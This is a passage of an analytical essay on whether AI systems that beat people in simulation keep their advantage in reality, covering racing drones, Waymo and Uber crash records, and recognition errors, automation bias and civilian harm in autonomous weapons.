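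### What the machines knew before they took off

| Contest | Course and light | Opponent | Sensors | Real data used | Advantage outside simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated sky | Exact state supplied | None needed | None reported | Not tested |
| X-62A, 2023 | Test airspace, light not reported | F-16, source of its position unclear | Not fully described | 21 test flights | No score published |
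| Swift, 2022 | Mapped track, same look as in training | Not detected | Familiar camera and inertial sensors | Flights on the track with motion capture | Won 15 of 25 races |
| MonoRace, 2025 | Mapped track, practice flights in the hall | Not detected | Supplied camera and inertial sensors | Labelled photographs and flight logs | Won all three heats |
| TII Racing, 2026 | Indoor course of gates | Human-piloted drone, detection not reported | Onboard vision | Not reported | Lost 4–5 |

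None of these cases provides measurements of the machine's advantage over people in both simulation and reality, which are needed to test whether the advantage survives the move. AlphaDogfight measured it in simulation, but no score from the real flights is public. The drone races measured it in reality, but nobody seems to have raced the same champions in the teams' simulators. Swift and MonoRace therefore show that software trained in simulation can beat people in the real world, but not whether its lead grew or shrank in the move from simulation.

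### Control and recognition

Both racing drones use cameras, so they do need perception, but of a narrow kind. The software has a map $m$ and uses an image $x$ to estimate the drone's own state $s$. A system that looks for targets has to estimate the label $y$ of an object that may be on no map:

$$\text{racing: } P(s \mid x, m), \qquad \text{recognition: } P(y \mid x).$$

A racing drone can therefore treat anything unexpected as an error. MonoRace predicts where the next gates should appear, examines that part of the image and rejects corners that don't fit. This made it robust to a faulty camera cable that corrupted many of its images. On one flight, it completed the course with half its images corrupted. On another, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed a gate before crashing into the next one.

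A person walking onto the course would not be on the map. MonoRace couldn't detect other drones, and it flew into one during a four-drone race. Stored positions can help a drone locate a gate obscured by a purple stripe of interference, but they don't reveal what an object is, so they wouldn't keep a classifier from mistaking a harvester for a tank.

The case for transfer is still serious. Two university teams trained control networks in simulation by quite different methods, and both teams' drones beat champions in physical races. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, argues that earlier machines mostly won on their "home turf", in simulated and structured environments, whereas MonoRace won on a track meant for people. Some of the machines' advantages should also hold in many other places. A computer's short reaction time doesn't depend on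 the colour of the walls, and the physics of a small drone changes less between halls than its camera images do. Drones could well keep an advantage over people in tasks that consist mainly of flying fast past known landmarks, or towards an object that a person has already picked out. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such speeds immediately suggest military uses, and armed drones in Ukraine already complete some attacks on their own.

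The case against is that the contests removed most of what makes a battlefield hard to perceive. Nobody disguised a gate or put up a false one, and the pilots and machines all had time to learn the course. The simulator's predictions were weakest where flight depended on vision. Organisers could test recognition more directly by changing the lighting or the shape of the gates on race day, without letting either side practise. Bahnam and colleagues expect that people would adapt to new shapes without training, while MonoRace works only with rectangular gates.

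## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driving comes closer than drone racing to providing measurements of a machine's advantage over people in both simulation and the real world. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has tested its software against simulated human drivers for years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. Police records and insurance claims show how often people crash in the same cities.

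### Replays of fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are too rare for a small fleet to show whether it prevents them, so Waymo's researchers studied past crashes instead. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and the vehicles' data recorders, without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then replaced vehicles in the reconstructions with a simulated Waymo car, but only light vehicles on roads that Waymo had mapped, with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). That left 72 crashes, with 91 vehicles to replace. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) justifies the exclusions on the grounds that Waymo's cars would not face the other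 situations.

In 52 cases, the simulated car replaced the vehicle whose driver had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the vehicle that had to respond, and it avoided 82% of the crashes. Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) reports that the simulated car failed to avoid or soften a crash only when another car hit it from behind.

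The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated car's normal programming kept it from speeding or running red lights, whereas police had recorded many of the original drivers as impaired. Replacing an impaired driver with any law-abiding one would prevent many of these crashes. The replays also include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't show mistakes that only software would make.

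The simulations didn't test recognition very hard either. The simulator imitated the sensors' range, noise and delays, and modelled how the software interprets their readings, based on measurements from a real car. This should reproduce errors that Waymo already knew about, but probably not a failure to recognise an object that nobody had thought to measure.

### A model of an attentive driver

Waymo's researchers then built a tougher opponent. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe a model driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It is always sober and always watching, and they acknowledge that no such driver exists. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that its response time follows a straight line:

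$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,(T_2 - T_1).$$

Here $T_1$ is the time of the first sign that something is wrong, and $T_2$ is the time when the danger becomes clear. A car that pulls out of a side road slowly leaves a longer interval between the two than one that pulls out quickly. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. The model driver then swerves, brakes or does both, and takes about 0.3 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 8.3 m/s².

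Sixteen of the Chandler replays required an emergency manoeuvre. The Waymo car prevented 12 of these crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver prevented ten and reduced the risk by 84%. Scanlon and colleagues report that the Waymo car did better in every event, but it can only have had a lower injury risk in the six where the model driver still crashed, and six reconstructed crashes are weak evidence of an advantage over attentive drivers.

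Waymo also sets its own test for new software and uses the model's performance as the pass mark. It can make the test stricter or easier by changing the model's response time.

The model driver also starts each emergency at the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison covers only reactions. This mattered in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, while an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. At the model's maximum braking, slowing from 14 to 6 mph takes about 0.4 seconds.

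If Waymo used the model as it did in Chandler, the 14 mph figure assumes that the human driver was also driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigation covers how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, which the model can't assess.

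### Crash rates on real roads

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and four co-authors published what appears to be the largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers so far, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of crash types, reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury also fell by a statistically significant amount.

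Earlier comparisons give a sense of the size of the advantage over people. The insurance figures come from third-party liability claims.

| Miles | Human benchmark | Reduction with Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crash rates from published research | 55% in police-reported crashes, 80% in crashes with a reported injury |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all cars | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
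| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, newest cars with driver assistance | 86% in property damage claims, 90% in injury claims |

The insurance differences are statistically significant. Like a narrow confidence interval, this mostly rules out luck in the number of crashes, but it doesn't show that the benchmark was fair.

People don't report every minor crash to the police, so raw police data make human drivers look safer than they are. The 7.1-million-mile comparison corrected for this and for vehicle and road type, but too large a correction for unreported crashes would make Waymo look better than it should. Insurance claims provide a separate check. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but this seems to explain little of the difference, because the reductions shrink by only two percentage points when Waymo is compared with the newest human-driven cars.

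The choice of routes is harder to correct for. Waymo decides where its cars drive, and an average for all drivers includes roads and weather that its cars avoid. The insurance researchers adjusted their benchmark by postal area, which helps, but two streets in the same area can carry very different risks. The average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is reasonable for estimating whether replacing today's drivers would prevent injuries, but beating that average doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person. The main evidence for that claim is still the simulation.

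Kusano, Scanlon and Trent Victor, who co-wrote the 2025 comparison, are listed as Waymo staff on the NIEON study. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also lists Victor in its references as an author of an earlier insurance study. Peer reviewers can check the method, but they can't count the company's miles themselves.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, using the reports that all driverless car companies must file with NHTSA. If the rate of one type falls by a fraction $r$ and the rate of all crashes by $R$, then

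$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{1-r}{1-R}.$$

For example, if all crashes fall by 80% and intersection crashes by 90%, the share of crashes that happen at intersections halves. The study's results are in the same direction as Kusano's. But the method can't detect a change that affects every crash type equally, so it supports the pattern of the reductions across crash types but not their size.

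Overall, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the roads where the cars operate. In that sense, the advantage found in simulation also appeared on real roads, though nobody has measured exactly how much of it did. The simulations compared the software with an attentive driver in fatal crashes, while the road data compare it with average drivers in crashes that were mostly much less serious.

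The result also comes from only one company's system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. Autoware.Universe showed only six of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

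### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car's software reported no sensor failure. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

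| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
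| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her past positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking steadily across the road. While the label stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle", it treated her as moving along her lane with the traffic.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on automatic braking. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 20 metres left. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. If the car couldn't avoid a collision after that second, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on the human operator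 to do more, and she had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone.

This was a covariate shift, because a woman pushing a bicycle looks different from most pedestrians, and she was crossing where the designers hadn't expected pedestrians. The NTSB says the design did not consider jaywalkers, so more pictures of people with bicycles might not have been enough. The place was familiar, since Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A count three months later recorded 66 pedestrians in one day on that stretch, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

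Volvo, which built the car, later simulated how its own emergency braking system would have performed if Uber hadn't switched it off. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the others. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it doesn't establish that the system would have recognised the pedestrian.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its side while students were getting off. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, according to the NTSB.

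The car had apparently recognised that it should stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for school buses, then moved off too soon. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that Waymo had designed the cars to keep out of the way of buses, and that they could treat waiting as an obstruction. The immediate fault was in a decision rule, but it resembles concept shift, because getting out of a bus's way is right for a city bus and wrong for a school bus with flashing lights.

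An update may have introduced the fault, since the recall covered software released on 20 August 2025 and later versions. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles the month before. If the August release introduced the fault, it could not have appeared during those miles. A crash record from several versions of the software is therefore weaker evidence about the latest one.

By late January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall that was meant to fix the problem. In one, on a clear morning, the car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus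 safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

### Glare, fog and dust

Bad visibility is a plainer case of covariate shift. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so a person must supervise it, and it has relied only on cameras since Tesla began dropping radar in 2021. NHTSA (2026) identified nine crashes in glare, dust or other airborne obscurants, one of them fatal. Tesla's software is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning or only one immediately before impact.

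Tesla started work on an update to that software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says that this is often the last step before a recall and that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for information.

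Nine crashes among millions of cars aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, and NHTSA suspects that others went unreported. The more important finding is that the system often failed to detect when it couldn't see. A human driver was present but didn't get enough time to take over.

### What made the move to real roads possible

Waymo's success depended on limiting where its cars drove as well as on good software. The cars drove only where the company had a detailed map, and its early service in Chandler stayed off motorways and faster roads. Uber's car also had a map and stayed out of heavy rain and snow, so such limits aren't enough on their own to make a car safe. But they do prevent the system from encountering many unfamiliar conditions.

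A driverless car can usually stop when its software is uncertain, which is a safer default than most machines have. The school-bus cases show a weakness in this default, since the software also has to identify when the car should stay stopped.

Waymo also gets a lot of feedback. By autumn 2025, its cars were driving about two million miles a week. When they passed school buses illegally, cameras on the buses recorded it, the school district complained and regulators demanded an explanation. Because Waymo owns the cars, it could update all of them. It also expanded gradually, and in Tokyo, it began in 2025 by having people drive its cars to collect data. Even so, Waymo took months to get its cars to follow one rule about school buses correctly.

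### What a weapon in combat would have

A weapon could have some of the same protections as a driverless car. A commander can restrict it to one area, a few hours and good weather. If it is unsure, it can hold fire, which is often as safe as stopping is for a car. Armies can also map the ground in advance, although bombardment changes it and people flee along roads that were empty the day before.

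This feedback is much harder to reproduce for weapons. When a driverless taxi makes a mistake, there are usually witnesses, video and a car that engineers can inspect, while a strike may leave none of these. Peacetime exercises can supply plenty of sensor data, but not data from real fighting. Gradual expansion also takes time, which an army that is losing ground doesn't have. Weapons also have to work against an enemy who is trying to deceive them, which taxis don't.

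In a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, also argues that hidden faults in driverless cars emerged only through real-world testing, and that relying on simulation alone for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She calls for physical test ranges and shared international test standards rather than an outright ban. Test ranges would probably catch many faults like the one in Tempe, where the software's designers had left out an ordinary situation, but they can't provide the millions of unplanned encounters that a taxi fleet has with the public.

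The best counter-argument is that people also mistake civilians for combatants. Larry Lewis of CNA, a US research organisation, wrote in 2018 that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. If software made fewer such mistakes, refusing to use it because it isn't perfect would lead to more deaths, as it would with driverless cars. Lewis suggests starting where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater or in air defence, and moving to harder settings later.

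He also cited a study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars. Waymo's later record suggests that a high early crash rate can fall. This strengthens the case for the gradual approach, and in those first settings a weapon might have many of the advantages Waymo had. But the human error rate has to be compared with a machine's at the same job, and Lewis gives no measured rate for the machine. Each new setting would also require a new record, because a weapon that has intercepted missiles over open water for years has had almost no practice at telling a farmer from a soldier.

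## How a recognition error leads to civilian harm

A wrong label hurts people only if a weapon strikes because of it. Several steps separate the label from the strike, and a person or a program could still stop the attack in most of them. Suppose an armed drone is searching for rocket launchers at dusk. A farmer is driving home in a lorry with a long grain pipe folded over the cab, and his two children are walking behind it.

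### From the sensor to the blast

Haze reduces the lorry to a few dozen grey pixels in the drone's camera. A closer pass or a second sensor could provide a better picture, though flying closer uses up battery and exposes the drone to gunfire.

The detection software draws a box around the lorry but not around the children, so no later step takes them into account unless someone looks at the picture again. Engineers could make such misses rarer by setting a low threshold for detecting people. A false alarm about a person does little harm here because it only delays a strike.

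The classifier then labels the lorry "rocket launcher, 0.91". A rule for abstaining or a monitor for unfamiliar inputs might catch the error, but both often miss objects that resemble the target. Next, the software compares the lorry with the target profile. A narrow profile can stop the attack even when the label is wrong. For example, a moving lorry doesn't match a profile that covers only stationary launchers with raised tubes.

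A person now reviews the match, unless the system is an autonomous weapon. In that case, whoever activates the weapon has to do the checking beforehand, by choosing a place and time with few civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends the lawfulness of such weapons, cites Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are not civilian.

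After the drone releases its missile, an operator may still be able to steer it away if someone is watching and the radio link works. The guidance system can also introduce a new error by switching from the lorry to a bus behind it. The warhead's size and fuse setting affect who dies besides the driver.

These checks protect the farmer much less if they all depend on the same evidence. The chance that a wrong target passes two checks is

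$$P(\text{passes both}) = P(\text{passes first}) \times P(\text{passes second} \mid \text{passes first}).$$

Two independent checks that each let through 10% of wrong targets together let through 1%. If the second check relies on the same grey pixels and accepts everything the first accepted, together they still let through 10%.

### Four failures with different remedies

The farmer's lorry is a case of a wrong label. Better sensors, training data or thresholds could prevent it.

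An attack can also be unlawful when the system labels the target correctly but the person or object is protected. For example, the system may correctly identify a soldier who has his hands up, or a type of truck that both the army and a civilian haulier use. Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender and those too badly wounded to defend themselves. *Bombs, Bots* argues that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands, and that the law doesn't require attackers to read minds. That seems right about the law on surrender, but it doesn't solve the problem of the truck, because it may be impossible to tell from the air who is using it.

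In another kind of failure, the attacker identifies the right target but hits the wrong place. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a pilot who wrongly associated information about a threat with the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked them. A second check of the coordinates might have prevented the attack, but better recognition of the enemy wouldn't necessarily have done so.

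Software can also select civilian objects while working exactly as designed, if the target description covers them. *Bombs, Bots* describes an anti-tank weapon that attacks heavy construction vehicles because they match its profile. It argues that, because commanders can foresee this problem, some uses of the weapon are unlawful but the weapon itself is not. This assumes that commanders know what the profile matches and what is in the area. If the description is "any lorry on the supply road after dark", a more accurate detector increases the risk to civilians because it finds more of the civilian lorries.

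Civilians also die in attacks on correctly identified targets. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* lists two causes of these deaths separately from misidentification: unnoticed civilians near the target and unexpected effects of the weapon, such as secondary explosions. The law permits some expected harm to civilians if it isn't excessive in relation to the military advantage and the attacker has taken feasible precautions.

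### Rare targets and false alarms

Most of what a drone records isn't a target. In an invented example, drones record 20,000 vehicles a day over a region where one in 200 is military.

| | Familiar conditions | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles detected | 95% | 80% |
| Civilian vehicles that cause a false alarm | 2% | 5% |
| Correct alarms per day | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms per day | 398 | 995 |
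| Share of alarms that are correct | 19% | 7% |

In familiar conditions, the detector wrongly flags only 2% of civilian vehicles, but about four in five of its alarms are for civilian vehicles. After the distribution shift, about 13 in 14 are. For even half the alarms to be correct in familiar conditions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.5%.

Armies can improve these figures without changing the detector by searching where targets are more common. On a road where one vehicle in five is military, 92% of alarms would be correct in familiar conditions and 80% after the shift. A commander's choice of area can therefore matter more than a large improvement in the software. But that choice depends on an estimate of who uses the road, and a few hundred families fleeing in their cars can make that estimate badly wrong within a day.

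### Errors with a common cause

Every copy of a program has the same faults. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, each with a 2% chance of striking a civilian vehicle, for an average of two such strikes per launch. If the drones' errors are independent, ten or more would strike civilian vehicles in fewer than one in 10,000 launches. But the errors might all come from one fault, such as confusion over a harvester used only in certain regions. In the extreme case, no drone strikes a civilian vehicle in 98% of launches, and all 100 do in the other 2%.

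Real cases probably lie between these extremes. If the errors of any two of $n$ drones have correlation $\rho$, and each drone errs with probability $p$, the number of wrong strikes has a variance of

$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

In this example, a correlation of 0.25 raises the standard deviation from 1.4 to 7.1, while the average stays at two. Tests in a region without those harvesters would not reveal the problem. The position paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may perform worse in tropical or East Asian settings, even if it was trained on images from many environments. The paper argues this point but does not measure the effect.

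Speed makes a shared fault more harmful because more strikes take place before anyone discovers it. If an army carries out $v$ strikes a day, a share $q$ of them are wrong because of the fault, and people need $T$ days to notice and stop, the number of wrong strikes is about

$$v \times q \times T.$$

If 20% of strikes involve such an error and the delay is three days, a unit that strikes twice a day makes about one such error in that time, and a unit that strikes 200 times a day makes about 120. The delay can be much longer. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes a US strike that killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, and his sheep. More than a month passed before news emerged that the US military had opened an inquiry, and an official admitted that the military was no longer confident it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure.

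One advantage of a shared fault is that a single update can correct every copy once engineers understand it. Human errors can also share causes. For example, crews who have read the same mistaken intelligence report may all misidentify the same car.

### What a human reviewer can catch

A distribution shift reduces the time an analyst has for each alarm. If one analyst spends a ten-hour day checking every alarm from the 20,000 vehicles, each alarm gets 73 seconds in familiar conditions but only 33 seconds after the distribution shift, when more of the alarms are false.

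Armies also adopt this software partly to save staff. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. These staffing figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target, though. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets from one system were probably incorrect.

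Even with enough time, reviewers may accept a machine's answer too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured it in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random, although participants didn't know this. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

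| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants had been explicitly warned that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. But the picture no longer contained the information they needed, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Changing an uncertain answer is reasonable if the adviser is probably better at the task, and participants in the online experiment did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend the task as a model of real targeting. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may come from a willingness to take anyone's advice.

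Kahn and colleagues did compare the two and found much less deference. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, and gave them ten or seven seconds for each. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education.

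In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. The cadets were hardly more willing to change their answer for an AI than for a person.

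This is encouraging, but the cadets weren't working analysts, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although its advice was no better. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. That trust could mislead a reviewer in the field if the extensive tests took place in conditions different from those in the field.

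The two experiments differ most in what people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the visible features with a guide. In the harder rounds, one feature was hidden, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because nobody could verify the answer. A reviewer who gets only the drone's grey picture of the farmer's lorry is in a similar position, and more training in resisting automation bias won't supply the details missing from the picture.

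Suppose a careful reviewer approves 90% of the correct alarms and 20% of the false ones. After the shift in the invented example, 72 military vehicles and 199 civilian ones would pass review. If the reviewer approves half the alarms without really looking, those numbers rise to 76 and 597. A diligent reviewer could also approve that many civilian vehicles if half the false alarms come from pictures that mislead both people and software. An independent source, such as another sensor or a call to someone who knows the village, can then help.

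Reliable software can make review harder too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. A long run of correct answers in familiar conditions may therefore leave reviewers poorly prepared for a distribution shift.

### How often people misidentify targets

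Larry Lewis estimates that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan, and this estimate is the usual starting point for a human baseline. He gives the examples of a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant, and a helicopter crew who attacked a convoy carrying women and children because they expected an attack. Lawfare quotes experts who had studied more than 2,000 incidents and who used a slightly different measure, attributing half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

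Neither figure is an error rate. They show what share of the harm came from misidentification, not how often soldiers misidentified someone. Let $M$ stand for a misidentification and $H$ for an incident that harms civilians. The estimate is roughly

$$P(M \mid H) \approx 50\%,$$

while a comparison with a machine requires the chance of $M$ each time a soldier has to identify somebody. Working that out would require the number of correct identifications as well, including the times when soldiers recognised civilians and held fire.

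Friendly-fire figures have the same limitation. Trabucco and Heller report in *Beyond the Ban* that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles the US lost. These figures show that trained crews mistake even their own side's vehicles for the enemy's. But friendly fire's share of the vehicle losses was so high partly because the enemy destroyed only eight.

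Khan (2021) found similar errors in air strikes by examining the US military's own assessments for *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*. WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* quotes examples from her article, in which the military had identified an elderly woman as a man linked to the Islamic State and a child as a "heavy object". Khan told Democracy Now! (2021) that she had obtained more than 1,300 such assessments, and that misidentification was common, mostly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. One source suggested to her that an official from the US aid agency had probably understood a scene because she had spent less time viewing such footage the way the military does. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the value of a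 checker whose errors differ from the analysts'.

Some of these errors came from intelligence rather than from what anyone could see. In ASU Now's *ASU professors say military is off when reporting civilian deaths* (2017), Khan attributed half of the deadly incidents she and a colleague had found to poor or outdated intelligence. In one, an Islamic State fighter had left about half an hour before the bomb fell.

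### The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bomb had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at the city's airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, gave an official account at a press briefing, which CENTCOM published as *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021).

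US forces had received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats, and one recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. That morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. The analysts watched the car for about eight hours, with up to six drones available for surveillance. Men picked up a bag, visited the office of an aid organisation and loaded the boot with items that the analysts took for explosives.

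At 4.51 p.m., the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, backed the car into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later, a missile hit the car, with its fuse set to detonate inside the vehicle. The team had reported two men at the scene and no civilians.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that the Kabul drone strike did not violate the law. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he attributed the strike to an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters that confirmation bias had made ordinary actions look suspicious. For example, the handover of a computer bag reminded analysts of the bag used in the airport bombing. Support teams could give the strike team context only through a secure chat. A careful study of the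 video also found evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch.

McKenzie maintained that the compound was an ISIS-K site, whereas Said thought the breakdown probably lay in linking the intelligence to that house and that car. On either account, the team correctly identified the car as a white Corolla, but the problem was that this description also fitted cars that had nothing to do with an attack. The missile hit exactly where the team aimed it, after they had misinterpreted the bags and failed to notice the children.

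A more accurate vehicle detector would have made no difference. Software that searched the courtyard for people might have saved the children if someone had acted on its warning, but the only forms visible in the video were partly hidden, which makes them hard for such software to detect too.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. McKenzie said the attack was "not a rushed strike", though he also said the threat had left no time to study the area's normal pattern of life. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that the rules reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, compared with "near certainty" for many other strikes.

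The military was slow to admit the mistake. Six of nine witnesses learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. McKenzie acknowledged the error 19 days after the strike, following investigations by the military and The New York Times.

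### Arkin, Sharkey and the evidence each side needs

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do. As Trabucco and Heller summarise his argument, a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can take risks to gather more information before it fires. It doesn't feel fear, hatred, hunger or exhaustion. It could have sensors that are better than human eyes and combine information from more sources more quickly. Arkin also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which soldiers disregard evidence that contradicts their expectations, and to report violations by the soldiers they work with.

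The psychological research that Trabucco and Heller review supports much of what he says about people. Noise, heat, sleep loss and especially stress impair soldiers' performance. Gunners who expect to see the enemy are more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile, and people holding a gun are more likely to think others are holding one.

But the Kabul strike team worked from Qatar and wasn't in danger, so it already had one of the advantages that Arkin hopes for. A program can also have something like expectations. If half the vehicles in its training data were tanks, it will tend to report too many tanks on a civilian road, even without fear or anger.

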